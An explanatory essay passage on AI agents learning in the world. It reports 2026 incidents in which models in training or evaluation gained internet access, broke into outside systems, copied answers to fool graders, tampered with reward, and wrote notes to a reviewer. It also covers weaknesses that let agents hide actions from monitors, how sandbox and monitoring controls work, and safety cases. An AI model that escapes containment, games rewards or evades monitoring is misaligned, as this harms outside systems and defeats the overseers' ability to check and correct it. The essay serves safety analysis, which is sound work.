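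Users can read and delete a note, but not a habit stored in the weights. They can also add limits, such as "ask before paying anyone new". Such a limit resembles a dont-disturb constraint, except that the agent's planner does not enforce it. The model reads the note along with the rest of its input and may give it too little importance. A program that shortens the notes to save space might also drop the limit, and the agent would forget it without any change to its weights.

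Agents that learn through notes do so on the user's real accounts. Training before release should not involve any real accounts if the training environment is closed.

### Training runs that act on the world

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained internet access from an environment that should have had none. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the model used this access to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training its most capable models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, after strengthening its containment.

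The incident matters because it happened while the model was still learning, before anyone had tested the policy the run would produce. Asking a chatbot a question does little harm, but the same access could have let the model do something worse.

More serious incidents had already happened during evaluations. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their cybersecurity abilities.

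OpenAI's investigation connected the Hugging Face break-in to earlier training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead gained access to the original and copied the answer, and the grader rewarded it.

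Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a pause before the September one. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

For several weeks, Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them, and others until Anthropic had improved the classifier that monitors for escape attempts.

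The number of people affected is hard to judge from these reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure does not separate training from testing and ordinary use.

### Habits from flawed environments

The agent that copied its answer was *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. An agent that trains on many environments can carry a hack from one to another. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions mentioned one. The model had also learned to add too many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three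 days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

A small share of flawed environments can be enough to teach a bad habit. Suppose a model trains on 100 environments and starts to look for answers outside the task whenever it gets stuck. In a sound environment this wastes time and lowers the reward by 0.05. In a flawed environment, where the task is impossible and honest work earns nothing, it raises the average reward by 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

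| Flawed environments | Gain in those | Loss in the others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 7 of 100 | 4.2 | 4.65 | −0.45 |

A model that cannot tell flawed environments from sound ones gets more reward by continuing to hack in all of them when ten are flawed, but by stopping when seven are. A model that can tell them apart would learn to hack only where doing so increases its reward, and would then look well behaved in most tests.

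In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and checked them. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, and reinstated those only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

To test what happens without this checking, Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in training or that reviewers had found hackable. It then put the model into simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents, in which another language model produced the results of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on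 building biological weapons if this would satisfy a grader.

The same model before this training misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several of Anthropic's released models. Since the training had rewarded cheating on tasks but not attacks on other companies, this is good evidence that reward hacking can spread well beyond the environments where it was learned.

The experiment does not show how much hacking is needed to produce the effect. Its 80 environments were chosen for their flaws, which makes them much worse than a production mix in which perhaps a tenth have problems. Training a second model for as long on 80 sound environments would separate the effect of the flaws from that of extra training. Since the scenarios were simulated, the model may have treated them differently from real systems.

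Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour, even in its own incidents. It found evidence that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking, but this approach depends on the developer noticing when it has failed. In a later account of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model cannot solve without exceeding its permitted scope.

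### What isolation protects and what it costs

The sandbox protocol discussed in 2002 was meant to preserve an agent's competence, but current sandboxes mainly protect other people. For example, an agent can delete a customer's account on a saved copy of a website without affecting the real customer.

The saved copy also leaves out much of what makes the live web difficult. No one else edits the pages while the agent works, so the agent is closer to being the sole cause of change, as Weld and Etzioni had assumed. There is also no supplier to complain about a cancelled order, so the agent will not learn that cancelling the wrong order did harm unless the designers add a penalty for it.

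Isolation is also expensive. OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security, and its monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet completely would mean stationing research teams inside them. According to InfoCom, he also doubted whether the safety gained would justify this burden for a company acting alone. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI's security engineer is more hopeful and considers sandboxing tractable, though harder than it sounds.

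A sandbox can also mislead the agent inside it. Anthropic had told its models that their test environments were simulated. When the models found evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

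Training can reward an agent for getting around obstacles, including the sandbox itself, so failures of isolation are not random accidents. OpenAI tested its own sandboxing by having teams of agents look for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from monitors, but they found previously unknown software flaws. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for purposes such as logging, and that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service involved.

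Monitoring is supposed to catch an agent that gets through. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

A monitor also has to act quickly. Under rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. Anthropic's classifier for cyber evaluations instead blocks a suspicious action before it runs.

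Using such a classifier during training may also teach the agent to evade detection. If every alarm reduces the agent's reward, training may strengthen either good behavior or evasion, since both prevent alarms. Anthropic therefore modified the version it uses in training so that it would not reward evasion.

Isolation cannot protect people from an agent after release. OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. The model also pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Nothing would contain such an agent in a user's mailbox, so OpenAI decided not to release it.

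OpenAI has not said when its isolation policy will end. Engadget reports that the company will keep its frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### Safety cases before training

Companies could also be required to argue beforehand that a training run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning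 run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The proposal covers the training itself, the containment around it and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of its recommendations:

- Developers should clean up flawed training data and penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
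- Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Developers should use versions of the model from the current run to search for weaknesses in the sandbox.
- They should store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can edit later.

The approval rules are stricter than those for an ordinary internal review. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

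These measures address the faults that the summer's incidents exposed, but a safety argument made before training may not hold throughout the run. The policy changes with every update, even though containment and monitoring can stay the same. An agent that stayed within its scope last week may not do so next week if a flawed environment has taught it a new hack in between. Gordon's agents verified their plans again after each change, but developers have no comparable check for a large neural network, so they can only repeat their tests as training proceeds.

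The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a separate statement of 18 November, covers both, with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

Independent reactions were favourable but guarded. thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought a company that fully implemented it would be far ahead of present practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute agreed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It offered to help develop technical standards but did not seek to impose requirements.

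An argument that a company writes and approves itself also needs outside checking. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The last question affects how reliably the others can be answered, because if a model could plan subversion undetected, a record without known attempts would be much weaker evidence.

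Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators will receive only some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that this falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
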